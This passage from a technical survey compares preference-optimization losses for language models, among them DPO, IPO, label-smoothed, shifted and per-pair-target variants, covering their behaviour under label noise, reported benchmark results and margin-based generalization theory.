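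Flipped labels affect the best margin differently under each loss. With 10% of labels flipped, the best logistic margin falls from infinity to 2.20 for a unanimous pair, from 4.60 to 2.11 for p = 0.99, and only from 0.41 to 0.32 for p = 0.6. The noise nearly erases the difference between 99% agreement and full agreement. The squared loss shrinks every margin by the same factor, 1 − 2ε, where ε is the fraction of labels flipped, so the factor is 0.8 here. The best hinge margin stays at 1. As long as ε is below one half, none of the margins changes sign, so with unlimited data random flips alone would not reverse any ranking.

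Individual wrong labels matter more when data is limited. If the model has already learned a correct gap of 50 nats for a mislabelled pair, the loss treats it as a pair at −50 nats. For any pair below zero, the logistic and hinge forces never exceed β, while the squared force keeps growing as the margin becomes more negative. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) finds the same difference using influence functions, which measure how much one data point changes the fitted model. A flipped pair has bounded influence in DPO but not in IPO.

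So bounded influence can't explain any robustness IPO has to wrong labels. A better explanation may be that the squared loss keeps margins small. When a pair's margin is at the target, a wrong label produces a gradient only twice as large as the one every pair receives at the start of training.

The logistic loss has a different weakness, even though its gradient is bounded. As margins grow, the gradient from correctly labelled pairs shrinks toward zero, while the gradient from mislabelled pairs approaches its maximum. At u = 5, one wrong label offsets 148 correct ones. Late in DPO training, most of the gradient can therefore come from pairs that the model ranks opposite to their labels, including the mislabelled ones.

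Robust statistics has a stricter standard than bounded influence: an estimator is "redescending" if a data point's influence falls back to zero as the point becomes more extreme. According to *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback*, none of the existing DPO variants it examines meets this standard. The Savage loss would produce a redescending push, which falls to about 1% of β at u = −5. But a correct label would be ignored in the same way if the model had that pair badly wrong.

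### Smoothing the labels or correcting for the flips

A developer who expects wrong labels can build the expected flip rate, s, into the loss. Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Mitchell proposed in 2023, does this by label smoothing:

(1 − s) · log(1 + exp(−u)) + s · log(1 + exp(u)).

Label smoothing at rate s gives DPO's loss a finite target margin instead of an unbounded one. The smoothed loss is the logistic loss for a pair with p = 1 − s, so its minimum is at a β-scaled margin of log((1 − s)/s), even for a pair with a single label. At β = 0.1, the target margin is 46 nats with 1% smoothing and 22 nats with 10%. Above the target, the gradient that reduces the margin never exceeds βs, whereas the squared loss's gradient keeps growing with the margin.

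Smoothing adds to any noise already in the labels. If 10% of the labels are flipped and the developer also smooths by 10%, the effective flip rate is 18%, and the best margin for a unanimous pair is 1.52 instead of 2.20.

Robust DPO (rDPO), from Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), uses the same two terms but subtracts the second:

[(1 − s) · log(1 + exp(−u)) − s · log(1 + exp(u))] / (1 − 2s).

If labels are flipped at random at rate s, this loss equals, on average, the ordinary logistic loss on clean labels. Its target margin is therefore the log-odds of the clean labels, which is infinite for a unanimous pair. When a pair has only one label, the loss has no lower bound, and the gradient pushing the margin up levels off at βs/(1 − 2s) instead of fading to zero. At s = 0.1 that is β/8. With a constant gradient, the margin would grow in proportion to the amount of training, much faster than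 the logarithmic growth under plain DPO.

cDPO and rDPO both aim at robustness but have opposite effects on the margin. cDPO adds a limit, while rDPO removes the one that label noise provides. At s = 0.1, the maximum pull of a wrong label is 0.9β under cDPO and 1.125β under rDPO. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* likewise finds that cDPO lowers DPO's maximum and rDPO raises it. rDPO suits a developer who wants accurate preference probabilities and has enough data to average out the flips, while cDPO makes more sense for staying near the reference model.

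### Measured margins with clean and noisy labels

Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, compared these optima with the margins of trained language models. They use an equation to describe how each pair's margin changes over time. With clean labels, it gives the same logarithmic growth for DPO as Kruzhilov's, and an exponential approach to 1/(2τ) for IPO. With a fraction ε of labels flipped, DPO's margin should stop at log((1 − ε)/ε)/β and IPO's at (1 − 2ε)/(2τ). They call the change in DPO a phase transition because any amount of noise makes the infinite margin finite.

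They trained their main model, Qwen3-8B, with LoRA, which adjusts small added matrices instead of the full weights. They set both β and τ to 0.1. Each pair consisted of a correct and an incorrect solution to a mathematics or programming problem, so the clean preferences were unanimous by construction. Azar and colleagues' argument should apply most strongly in this case. The table gives the final margins in nats, with the predicted values in the column headings.

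| Dataset | DPO, clean (no limit) | DPO, 10% flipped (22) | IPO, clean (5) | IPO, 10% flipped (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 465 | 44 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| GSM8K | 257 | 41 | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| MBPP | 160 | 46 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| AIME | 15 | 8.8 | −0.3 | −0.4 |

DPO's margins were clearly larger than IPO's on the first three datasets. They reached hundreds of nats with clean labels and about 45 with noisy ones, while IPO's stayed below 10 with both. AIME has only 30 problems, and the model could hardly ever solve them. Six other models from several developers showed the same contrast with clean labels, with margins of 204 to 629 nats for DPO and 0.5 to 7.2 for IPO.

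The predicted margins fit the measurements less well. For DPO with 10% noise, log(9)/β is 22 nats, half the 44 measured on MATH. A smaller experiment on 500 MATH problems gave margins of 1,041, 114, 97 and 64 nats at noise rates of 0, 5, 10 and 20%. For the three noisy runs, the formula gives 29, 22 and 14 nats, about a quarter of the measured values.

Xu and colleagues account for the difference by replacing β with a fitted value, β/4.4 for the small experiment and about β/1.9 at full scale. With β/4.4, the formula gives 130, 97 and 61 nats, so it roughly captures how the margin depends on the noise rate. It doesn't predict the margin's size, because they have no way to calculate the fitted value in advance.

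The margin settles where the pushes from correct and flipped labels cancel, and doubling both leaves that point unchanged, so a difference in training speed can't explain the factor of two. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and attribute the shift to interactions between pairs that share parameters. The runs may also have ended before the margins settled, or the reported margins may include some preference that the reference model already had, since the paper mostly defines the margin from the trained model's probabilities alone.

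The clean DPO margins also suggest that pairs affect one another. At 465 nats and β = 0.1, the logistic push on a pair is below 10⁻²⁰, too small for the pair to have reached that margin on its own. Updates made for harder pairs must have raised its margin, helped by an optimizer that rescales small gradients. The final margin also varied widely with the random seed. Four clean runs of 1,000 steps ended at 152, 348, 785 and 2,219 nats. The lowest is not far above the 114 nats of the run with 5% noise, so single runs are weak evidence for a sharp transition at small noise rates.

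IPO's margin stayed bounded but often missed its target. On MATH it ended at 0.4 nats instead of 5, and noise raised the margin when it should have lowered it. When Xu and colleagues varied τ on clean data, a target of 50 nats produced a margin of 45.9, 25 produced 26.2, 10 produced 8.0, 5 produced 3.3, and 2.5 produced 4.9. The average error was 33%, most of it from the smallest target.

They also varied γ, which here is the weight on the rejected response's term in the DPO margin, not a target margin. At γ = 1 the loss is ordinary DPO, and at γ = 0 the explicit penalty on the rejected response disappears. Accuracy in ranking correct solutions above incorrect ones was 66% at γ = 0 on 50 hard MATH examples. It averaged 97% at γ = 0.5 and 87% at γ = 0.75, while ordinary DPO ranged from 82 to 98% across three seeds. The weight on the rejected response therefore affected ranking, even though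 the loss is unbounded at every γ.

Finally, Xu and colleagues added label smoothing to SimPO, a logistic loss that uses no reference model and divides log-probabilities by response length, and called the result TPO-S. In a sweep on the UltraFeedback data, raising the smoothing from 1 to 20% lowered the final margin from 1,605 to 341 nats. The margins fell in the predicted order but were 20 to 40 times the predicted values, which they again attributed to the fitted β. A mismatch in units may be the simpler explanation. Since the loss divides by length, its predicted stopping point of 29 nats at 5% smoothing is per token. If the measured 832 nats is a total over a response of several hundred tokens, it amounts to only a few nats per token, and training never came near the stopping point. The margin for SimPO without smoothing passed 500 nats and was still growing, but three of the five smoothed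 runs also ended above 500. The sweep shows that smoothing reduces the margin but gives little evidence that the margin had settled.

On IFEval, a benchmark that uses a program to check whether a model followed instructions, TPO-S had the highest average score on all three models tested, beating plain SimPO by 0.3, 0.5 and 2.6 points. cDPO, which adds smoothing to DPO, scored lower than DPO on every model, by 1 point on average. IPO scored about 1 point below DPO on two models and 1.6 below on the third. A finite optimum therefore did not reliably improve scores in these experiments, and its effect depended on the rest of the loss.

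### Whether noise damages the ranking

A smaller margin under noise doesn't mean a worse ranking, so the margins of Xu and colleagues don't show which loss is more robust. Im and Li studied ranking directly, using the share of new pairs with a margin of zero or less. Their theory covers DPO, IPO and SLiC together and describes an early stage of training, when the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value.

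In their model, prompts form two clusters in the language model's embedding space, and the preferred response, a single token, depends on the cluster. A fraction ε of the training labels is flipped. They prove that the error on new pairs stays exponentially small for noise rates up to nearly one half, if the clusters are tight and far enough apart and there are enough samples. The number of samples needed grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)², so 40% noise requires about 16 times as much data as 10% noise. At 50% noise the labels carry no information, and the expected error is one half.

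One theorem covers all three losses because, at the start of training, every pair receives the same push under each of them. Random label flips multiply the average push by 1 − 2ε without changing its direction, and more data reduces the remaining random error. The losses begin to treat pairs differently only later in training, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer a bounded margin to an unbounded one.

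Im and Li then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B for two epochs on statements from Anthropic's model evaluations, with noise rates from 0 to 50% and ten runs per setting. They tested a desire to remove safety precautions, whose positive and negative examples have similar embeddings, and a willingness to make acausal trades, whose examples lie further apart. Under all three losses, accuracy declined at lower noise rates for the first behaviour than for the second. Models that separated the examples more widely were also more robust to noise, with the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B highest on both measures and the smaller Llama-3.2-3B lowest.

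## Does adding a target to the loss stop the margin there, and should every pair have the same target?

Label smoothing gives the logistic loss a finite target. Several methods seem to do the same more simply, by subtracting a constant γ from the margin inside the loss:

−log σ(u − γ).

Papers usually call γ a "target margin" because the chosen response has to win by γ before the loss is as low as it would be at a tie without γ. The margin doesn't stop growing at γ, despite the name.

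### A shift moves the curve without flattening it

With the shift, the push on the log-ratio gap ρ becomes βσ(γ − u). At u = γ it is 0.5β, the same as ordinary DPO gives every pair at the start of training. At u = γ + 5 it is 0.0067β, small but still positive. The table compares pushes for a target of 1, in units of β.

| Margin u | Logistic, no shift | Logistic, shifted by 1 | Hinge | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
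| 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.0025 | 0.0067 | 0 | −10 |

The hinge and squared losses stop widening a pair's margin at the target. The shifted logistic loss keeps widening it, and at large margins its gradient is e^γ times that of the unshifted loss. In Kruzhilov's formula, a shift of γ raises the practical ceiling by γ/β, or 10 nats for γ = 1 and β = 0.1.

When annotators disagree, the best margin is still finite, but the shift raises it too. A shift of 1 moves the best margin from 0.41 to 0.73 if annotators split 60 to 40, and from 2.20 to 3.10 if they split 90 to 10. A target shift therefore makes the model more confident than the annotators' votes justify, and it doesn't limit the margin when the votes are unanimous.

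### SimPO and DPO with an offset

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, combined a shift with a different way of scoring responses. Their loss is

−log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l|x) − γ ),

where |y| is the number of tokens in a response. The score is the average log-probability per token under the model in training, and there is no reference model. They chose it because it is close to the quantity that guides generation. In their DPO runs, the order of the implicit rewards and the order of the average log-probabilities agreed on only about half of the training pairs. Dividing by length also matters in its own right. A sum of log-probabilities penalizes long responses, so a model trained on sums has to inflate the probability of a long chosen response to make it win. When they removed the division, the model drifted toward longer and worse text.

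Without a reference model, the margin no longer starts at zero. If the chosen response averages −1.0 nats per token and the rejected one −0.8, the SimPO margin at β = 2 starts at −0.4. Meng and colleagues recommend β between 2 and 2.5 and γ between 0.5 and 1.5, so γ corresponds to a difference of 0.2 to 0.75 nats per token. For two responses of 200 tokens each, that is 40 to 150 nats in total.

IPO pulls a margin back down to its target, while SimPO keeps raising it. SimPO's shift, γ, is still sometimes grouped with IPO's target, and Meng and colleagues call the two similar. They report that divergence from the starting model stayed low even though SimPO keeps raising the margin, and credit a small learning rate, varied training data and the model's resistance to forgetting, all of which lie outside the loss. They also found that response quality rises with γ at first and falls when γ is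 too large.

DPO with an offset (ODPO), which Amini, Vieira and Cotterell proposed in 2024, keeps the reference model and subtracts the offset from DPO's margin. According to *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), ODPO's offsets come from a reward model that also labels the pairs. A pair with a large reward difference gets a large offset. The loss is still logistic, so the offset, like SimPO's γ, doesn't stop the margin from growing past it.

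### Which per-pair methods limit the margin

A single target treats a slightly better response and a much better one alike. Even DPO doesn't treat all pairs quite alike. *AMaPO* (Deng, Feng and Lei, 2025) points out that if the margin is measured on the trained model's probabilities alone, DPO is a shifted loss whose shift is β times the reference model's own log-probability gap. In the first section's worked example, where the reference favoured the rejected response by 4 nats, the shift is −0.4. DPO therefore needs a smaller margin to reach the same loss on pairs that the reference model gets wrong.

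Newer methods set each pair's target deliberately. They draw on different sources of information, and most of them only move the logistic curve.

| Method | What sets the target for a pair | Effect when the pair has one label |
|---|---|---|
| ODPO, RDPO | reward or rating gap | shift, no limit |
| γ-PO | the pair's current margin; larger margin, larger target | shift, no limit |
| AMaPO | the pair's current margin; smaller margin, larger target | shift, no limit |
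| DPO-PoP | the current margin of a weaker preference | shift, no limit |
| Margin-adaptive DPO | reward gap | reweighting, no limit |
| MMPO | rating gap | finite best margin |
| Distilled DPO, REBEL | reward gap | finite best margin |

### Soft labels and regression

*Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (MMPO; Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2024) applies label smoothing with a different rate for every pair. It converts the difference in quality ratings, m, into a target probability σ(γm), where γ is now a scale rather than a shift, so the best margin is exactly γm. In the paper's example, a nine-point rating difference gives a target probability of 95% and a best margin of 2.9, while a three-point difference gives 70% and 0.85. As in cDPO, the loss pulls margins above γm back only weakly.

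They trained Gemma and Llama 3 models on UltraFeedback, which has GPT-4 ratings of responses, and on SHP, which uses Reddit votes instead. They then tested the models on MT-bench, 80 two-turn conversations that GPT-4 scores from 1 to 10. With Gemma-7B on UltraFeedback, MMPO scored 7.53 and DPO 7.40. On the noisier SHP data, DPO lowered the model's score from 6.84 to 6.49, while MMPO raised it to 7.23. With Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback, MMPO scored 7.58 and DPO 7.41.

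On UltraFeedback, a finite target did not help when every pair had the same one. Smoothing every label by the same 10 or 20% gave 7.12, below plain DPO, and IPO, which uses one target for all pairs, gave 6.50. Discarding the SHP pairs with close scores raised DPO to 7.08, which is most of MMPO's gain on that dataset, but discarding close pairs on UltraFeedback made DPO worse. MMPO's predicted preference probabilities had an average error of 0.10 on held-out human preferences, compared with 0.20 for DPO. In the third epoch, DPO's margin on validation pairs rose sharply as its MT-bench score fell, while MMPO showed neither change.

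Regression goes further than soft labels by using the reward gap itself as the target. Distilled DPO, from Fisch and colleagues, minimizes (u − Δ)², where Δ is the reward gap that a separate reward model assigns to the pair. This is the squared loss with a separate target for each pair. REBEL (Gao and colleagues, 2024) repeats this kind of regression over several rounds. It measures the log-ratio gap against the model from the previous round, so the target limits only the change within each round. If the rewards stay the same, ten rounds can move the model ten times as far from its starting point as one round.

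### Two opposite rules for using the model's own margins

Ratings cost money, and many datasets lack them. γ-PO and AMaPO instead set their targets using the model being trained, but their rules contradict each other.

In *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025) assume that a small current margin means a pair is probably ambiguous or mislabelled. Their method, γ-PO, chooses the targets that minimize the shifted loss, with a penalty for making the targets unequal across pairs. Lowering a target reduces the loss most where the margin is small, so those pairs get low targets and pairs with large margins get high ones. In practice, the target rises with the margin along an S-shaped curve within a narrow range.

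The γ-PO paper argues that its per-pair targets amount to label smoothing, with more smoothing for ambiguous pairs, but the correspondence is loose. The paper's formula equates the values of the two losses, which gives a negative smoothing rate for a correctly ranked pair with a lowered target. Equating the gradients instead gives the positive rate the argument needs, but γ-PO's gradient never reaches zero, so unlike label smoothing, it sets no finite target for the margin.

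For the main test, each of four instruction-tuned models generated five responses to every UltraFeedback prompt, and a reward model picked the best and worst. Each score below is the mean of the length-controlled and raw win rates on AlpacaEval 2 (805 instructions, judged by GPT-4) and the win rate on Arena-Hard (500 harder prompts). γ-SimPO is SimPO with γ-PO's targets.

| Model | IPO | DPO | SimPO | γ-SimPO |
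|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 35.2 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 47.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 19.9 | 19.9 | 26.9 | 29.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58.4 | 64.6 | 63.6 | 66.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.4 | 39.5 | 40.2 | 46.0 |

The headline gain of 4.4% is relative, averaged over the twelve underlying scores and measured against the best competing method on each. Training took less than 1% longer. Sun and colleagues also tested Mistral-7B with some of the labels flipped. γ-SimPO scored 26.3 to SimPO's 24.9 with 10% flipped, and 24.7 to 23.1 with 20% flipped. Although γ-SimPO beat SimPO at every noise level tested, it was more sensitive to noise, losing 4.3 points between clean labels and 20% flips, while SimPO lost 3.8 and SimPO with a constant amount of label smoothing lost 3.0.

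Deng and colleagues instead take a small margin as a sign that the model hasn't learned the pair yet. Their method, AMaPO, starts from SimPO's length-normalized score and computes the mean and standard deviation of the margins in each batch. Pairs above the mean get no shift, while a pair below it gets a shift of βe^g, where g is the mean times the pair's distance below it in standard deviations. This makes the push jump at the mean. With β = 3, which worked best, and a batch mean of 1, a pair just above the mean receives a push of 0.27 (in units of the margin) and a pair just below it receives 0.88. The rule also assumes that the mean is positive, since with a negative mean the better-ranked pairs would get the shifts. Pairs with no shift are still pushed, so the margins of well-ranked pairs keep widening.

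AMaPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 1.4 to 4.4 points above SimPO's across the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. On the Llama base model it reached 26.4%, against 22.0% for SimPO, 18.2% for DPO, 14.4% for IPO and 12.3% for SLiC. The baseline scores for Mistral exactly match those Meng and colleagues published, so these comparisons are probably with earlier runs.

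With the Mistral base model, AMaPO also correctly ranked 83% of pairs with new kinds of prompts and responses, compared with 76% for SimPO and 67% for DPO. With the Llama base model, AMaPO and SimPO differed by less than one percentage point. The test ignores the reference model, which puts DPO at a disadvantage.

The ablation casts doubt on the reasoning behind the method. On the Llama base model, giving shifts to well-ranked pairs too lowered the win rate from 26.3% to 22.3%. On the instruction-tuned Llama, the same change raised it from 46.1% to 48.6%, the best of any variant, although the MT-bench score fell from 7.2 to 6.7.

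Both rules beat a fixed shift, but they make conflicting assumptions about what a small margin means. It's impossible to tell from a small margin alone whether the label or the model is wrong. γ-PO pushes less on such a pair, which protects against bad labels but leaves real mistakes uncorrected, while AMaPO pushes hardest on the mislabelled pairs that the model has ranked correctly. The two papers used different reward models to select their training pairs, so their scores don't show which rule is better. Some of the gain may come from having another setting to tune.

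### Reweighting in place of a target

*Margin Adaptive DPO* (MADPO; Rho, 2025) first trains a reward model on the preference data, then multiplies each pair's DPO loss by a weight. Let h be the reward gap in favour of the labelled winner. The weight is σ(ch)/σ(h), where c is above 1 for small gaps and below 1 for gaps larger than a threshold. If the reward model strongly contradicts the label, MADPO sets the weight to 1, because the formula would otherwise make it very large.

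Rho proves that the best margin is ch, which would amount to an adjustable target. But the proof averages over both possible labels in the proportions that the reward model predicts. When a pair has only one label, a weight only rescales the gradient, and the best margin is still infinite. Even with both labels, the weight of 1 for strongly contradicted labels removes most of the intended damping. For a pair above the threshold, the best margin is h + log(σ(ch)/σ(h)), which is at most log 2 (about 0.69) below h.

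Amplification of close pairs is stronger. With c = 4, the loss treats a 60–40 split as if it were 83–17. MMPO does the reverse and gives close pairs small targets. As a side effect, MADPO's weights also depend on whether a label agrees with the reward model. At a reward gap of 1, a label that agrees has a weight of 1.34 and one that contradicts it has a weight of 0.07. MADPO may therefore succeed partly because it discounts labels that look wrong.

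Rho tested it on Reddit summaries with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using about 98,000 human-labelled pairs for training and 1,000 prompts for evaluation. Gemini 3 Flash judged each comparison in both orders. The net win rate (wins minus losses) was 65 to 68% over IPO, 31 to 35% over DPO and 2 to 11% over β-DPO, which adapts β for each batch. Against the untuned model, amplification alone reached 80 to 83%, damping alone 48 to 52% and plain DPO 42 to 45%. Damping's small contribution is expected, given the log 2 limit. Adding damping to amplification raised the net win rate by 5 points when the model always chose its most probable next token, and made no clear difference otherwise. Rho cautions that these results all come from one model family and one task.

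### Asking which preference is stronger

Numerical ratings are hard to give consistently. Chittepu and colleagues replace them with another comparison: given two labelled pairs, which preference is stronger? If A beats B more clearly than C beats D, then the reward gap between A and B should exceed the gap between C and D. Their method, DPO-PoP, uses the weaker pair's current margin as the shift for the stronger pair:

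−log σ(u_strong − clip(u_weak)).

The gradient passes only through u_strong, because otherwise the model could lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference. The weaker margin comes from a slowly updated copy of the model and is clipped between 0 and 10, because unclipped shifts made training unstable. The clip limits the shift, but the margin can still grow. At β = 0.1, a shift of 10 corresponds to a gap of 100 nats.

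They built the comparisons from UltraFeedback's ratings in two ways, each producing about twice as many comparisons as there were pairs. Iterative sampling matches every pair with weaker ones, so all pairs receive equal training. Random sampling draws two pairs at a time and trains on the stronger, so strong preferences dominate and the weakest hardly appear. The baselines were plain DPO, DPO with a fixed shift of 1, DPO with a shift equal to the rating gap, and DPO with its loss multiplied by the rating gap. The results for Llama-3.2-3B are averages over six runs. They measured win rates with UltraRM, a reward model trained on UltraFeedback.

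| Method | Held-out accuracy (%) | RewardBench (%) | Win rate over DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.2 | 75.5 | – |
| Fixed shift | 71.2 | 75.8 | 54.9 |
| Rating-gap shift | 71.9 | 77.5 | 61.3 |
| Rating-gap weight | 72.1 | 77.1 | 53.7 |
| DPO-PoP, iterative | 80.0 | 76.7 | 57.8 |
| DPO-PoP, random | 71.1 | 78.9 | 62.4 |

The iterative variant was by far the most accurate on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, which resemble the training data. On RewardBench, a collection of preference pairs from other sources, and in response quality, it beat plain DPO but did worse than the random variant. It gained accuracy on weak preferences but lost some on strong ones, and its score on RewardBench's reasoning pairs fell from 76% to 70%. The pattern was the same for Llama-3.1-8B, where the iterative and random variants had held-out accuracies of 82% and 71% and win rates of 56% and 63%, respectively.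 On AlpacaEval 2, the smaller model's length-controlled win rate was 14.2% with the random variant, 12.4% with the rating-gap shift and 11.7% with DPO.

The extra comparisons doubled the training, but training the baselines for two epochs didn't close the difference. Their held-out accuracy fell by 2 to 3 points, and their best win rate was 59.5%. With only 7,500 preferences but more comparisons per preference, the random variant reached a win rate of 77%, against 60% for the rating-gap shift. Chittepu and colleagues also had GPT-4.1-mini compare preferences directly, starting from 5,000 pairs. The win rate was 62.2%, against 56.9% for the rating-gap shift, although RewardBench scores were nearly equal.

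They explain the difference between the two variants with a bound for linear reward models. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate on new pairs is at most

L/log 2 + (2ΛR/n) · √(Σ 1/mᵢ²) + √(2 log(2/δ)/n).

L is the average shifted loss on the n training pairs, mᵢ is the shift for pair i, and Λ and R limit the sizes of the weights and features. Small shifts make the middle term large, and iterative sampling includes many of them. Larger shifts also raise L, so increasing them doesn't lower the bound indefinitely. The theorem offers an intuition for the result more than a derivation, because a shift of zero, which the clipping allows, makes the middle term infinite, and because the theorem takes the shifts as given with the data, whereas DPO-PoP computes them from the model as it trains.

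When Chittepu and colleagues flipped 10, 30 and 50% of the comparisons at random, win rates fell, as expected if the information in the comparisons matters. But the iterative variant's held-out accuracy rose slightly, even though a comparison carries no information about strength when 50% are flipped. In another test, they flipped close comparisons more often. At the highest noise setting, comparisons with a three-point difference in strength were correct only about 55% of the time, yet the random variant's win rate was 59%, up from 56% at the lowest setting. So part of the benefit may come from varying the shifts and from which pairs receive training, whatever the pairs' true strengths.

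### What rating gaps provably add

A yes-or-no label gives little information about the size of a large reward gap. An annotator almost always prefers the better response whether it is ahead by 5 or by 8, so an algorithm needs many labels to tell the two gaps apart. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, show how much measuring the gap directly can reduce the number of labels needed.

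Their RDPO adds the rating to the reward in the RLHF objective and repeats DPO's derivation, which gives a logistic loss with the shift (β/β₁)Δ. Here Δ is the rating gap, and β₁ is smaller the more one trusts the ratings. Because Δ changes sign when the label does, the best margin for a divided pair is the log-odds plus the shift. They also give a squared-loss version, RIPO. A third method, ML-RDPO, treats ratings as noisy measurements and adds (Δ − u)²/(2V) to the DPO loss, where V is the variance of the noise. Its best margin is above the rating gap by less than V. In their experiments V was 0.01, so ML-RDPO was practically a regression of the margin on the rating gap.

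The theorems bound how far the trained model falls short of the best KL-regularized model. If true rewards lie between 0 and R, ML-RDPO's bound is proportional to

√( C · min{R²e^R, R² + V} · log(|Π|/δ) / N ),

where N is the number of pairs, |Π| the number of models under consideration, δ the chance that the bound fails, and C measures how poorly the data covers the responses that those models might produce. Known bounds for methods that use only labels grow exponentially in R. For R = 5 and V = 1, the minimum falls from about 3,700 to 26, so the same guarantee needs roughly one 140th of the data. For RDPO, the corresponding factor is the smaller of DPO's statistical error and the mean squared error of the rating gaps. Accurate ratings improve on DPO's guarantee, and poor ones leave it intact.

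The proofs assume that the class of models contains the ideal one. They also restrict the search to models whose margins, after subtracting any shift, stay between −R and R. The shifted loss doesn't enforce this restriction, so the theory's limit on the margin comes from a separate constraint. When Viano and colleagues added a penalty to RDPO for margins outside that range, results improved on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

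RDPO had the highest win rate in three of six tests, which used three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. ML-RDPO beat DPO even when half of the pairs lacked ratings.

### Errors in the targets

A per-pair target carries over the mistakes of whoever supplies it. Regression passes on the full error. If the target margin equals the rating gap, a one-point rating error moves the target by 10 nats at β = 0.1. A shift passes on the error in proportion to β/β₁.

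A uniform target is also wrong, because it assigns the same gap to every pair. Its mean squared error is at least the variance of the true gaps, so individual targets are closer to the truth on average whenever the ratings' mean squared error is below that variance. This is easy for a competent rater to achieve when the dataset has both close and lopsided pairs, but it is hard when every pair is close.

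Viano and colleagues tested the objection by swapping the two responses' ratings in 10% and 30% of pairs. With β₁ = 1/10, RDPO's performance hardly changed. With β₁ = 1/40, which makes the shift four times the rating gap, it deteriorated quickly. The safe setting depends on how accurate the ratings are, which a developer rarely knows. Their formula for the best β₁ includes that accuracy as a term, and in practice they tried five values on one model and kept the best.

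Rho answers with a theorem that the error in MADPO's loss shrinks as the reward model is trained on more data. The theorem assumes that the reward model can represent the true rewards, so it covers errors from limited data but not systematic bias. MADPO's reward model learns from the same labels as the policy, so it can smooth out their noise but adds no independent evidence about which response is better.

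Systematic errors are harder to rule out than random ones because more data doesn't average them away. Chittepu and colleagues took their training ratings from UltraFeedback and used a judge trained on the same dataset, so a bias in the ratings could raise the win rate instead of lowering it. The results on AlpacaEval 2 are better evidence because it has a separate judge. The corruption tests used random swaps, random flips and added noise. A reward model that overrates long answers would instead set the target too high whenever the chosen response is the longer one, and none of these experiments measured the effect of that error.

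## Does a larger margin on the training pairs mean better generalization?

If a model ranks every training pair correctly by a wide margin, it should also rank similar new pairs correctly. Learning theory makes this intuition precise, but the formal version does not depend on the margin's raw size.

### The margin relative to the weights

Interest in margins grew out of boosting, a method that combines many crude classifiers into one. Test error kept falling as researchers added classifiers, even after training error had reached zero. In 1998, Schapire and colleagues proposed that this happened because the margins were growing. *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes* (Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues, 2020) recounts this history and restates a bound for linear classifiers that Bartlett and Mendelson published in 2002.

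To apply it to preference pairs, let z be the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one, and suppose that the margin is linear, u = w · z. This is the special case in which DPO is logistic regression. If every training pair has a margin of at least γ, then with high probability

share of new pairs ranked against their label ≤ 4R‖w‖ / (γ√n) + a sampling term.

Here n is the number of training pairs, R is the typical (root-mean-square) length of z, and ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. The sampling term accounts for the chance that the training set is unrepresentative, and it also shrinks as n grows. Chittepu and colleagues gave a bound of the same kind for shifted losses.

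The main term of the bound depends on the normalized margin, γ/‖w‖. Multiplying all the weights by ten makes both the margins and ‖w‖ ten times larger, so this term doesn't change. The rankings don't change either. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, gives a similar bound for least squares and points out that without normalization one could reach any margin by scaling up the parameters.

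A rise in DPO's logged margin from 5 to 50 does not by itself indicate better or worse generalization, because it would lower the bound only if the weights had grown by less than a factor of ten. For deep networks, *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) divides a "spectral complexity", computed from the norms of the layers' weight matrices, by the margin. This also measures the margin relative to the size of the weights, but the normalizer is harder to compute and there is less agreement on which one to use.

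### Where the logistic loss takes the weights

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out what happens to the normalized margin when the raw margin grows forever. They assumed separable data, meaning that some weight vector ranks every training pair correctly. Gradient descent on the logistic loss, with a small enough step size and from any starting point, then follows

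w(t) = ŵ log t + a remainder,

where t is the number of steps and the remainder stays bounded for almost every dataset. The vector ŵ is the shortest one that gives every pair a margin of at least 1, which is the solution of a hard-margin support vector machine (SVM). Its direction has the largest possible normalized margin.

The weights grow logarithmically, like the single-pair gap in Kruzhilov's calculation, and they also turn toward the maximum-margin direction, although the loss has no explicit term for it. This happens because a pair's push on the weights decays exponentially as its margin grows, so a pair with a margin of 10 pushes about 22,000 times as hard as a pair with a margin of 20. After a while, only the pairs with the smallest margins, the support vectors, noticeably affect the direction of the weights.

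The theorem holds for other smooth, decreasing losses with an exponential tail, including the exponential loss. At large margins, a uniform target shift only multiplies the gradient by a constant, so the theorem implies that in a linear model with separable data, the shift changes how fast the weights grow but not the direction they eventually approach.

Over t steps, the training loss falls like 1/t, but the gap between the normalized margin and its maximum shrinks only like 1/log t, which is very slow. The weight vector needs about a million steps to reach twice the length it had after 1,000. A DPO run of one or two epochs may therefore end far from the limit. The direction of the weights also depends on the optimizer. In a small experiment by Soudry and colleagues, gradient descent with and without momentum tended to the maximum-margin direction, while Adam's solution separated the data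 but still pointed in a different direction after two million epochs. Since developers usually fine-tune language models with Adam or a close relative, the theorem describes an idealized version of DPO.

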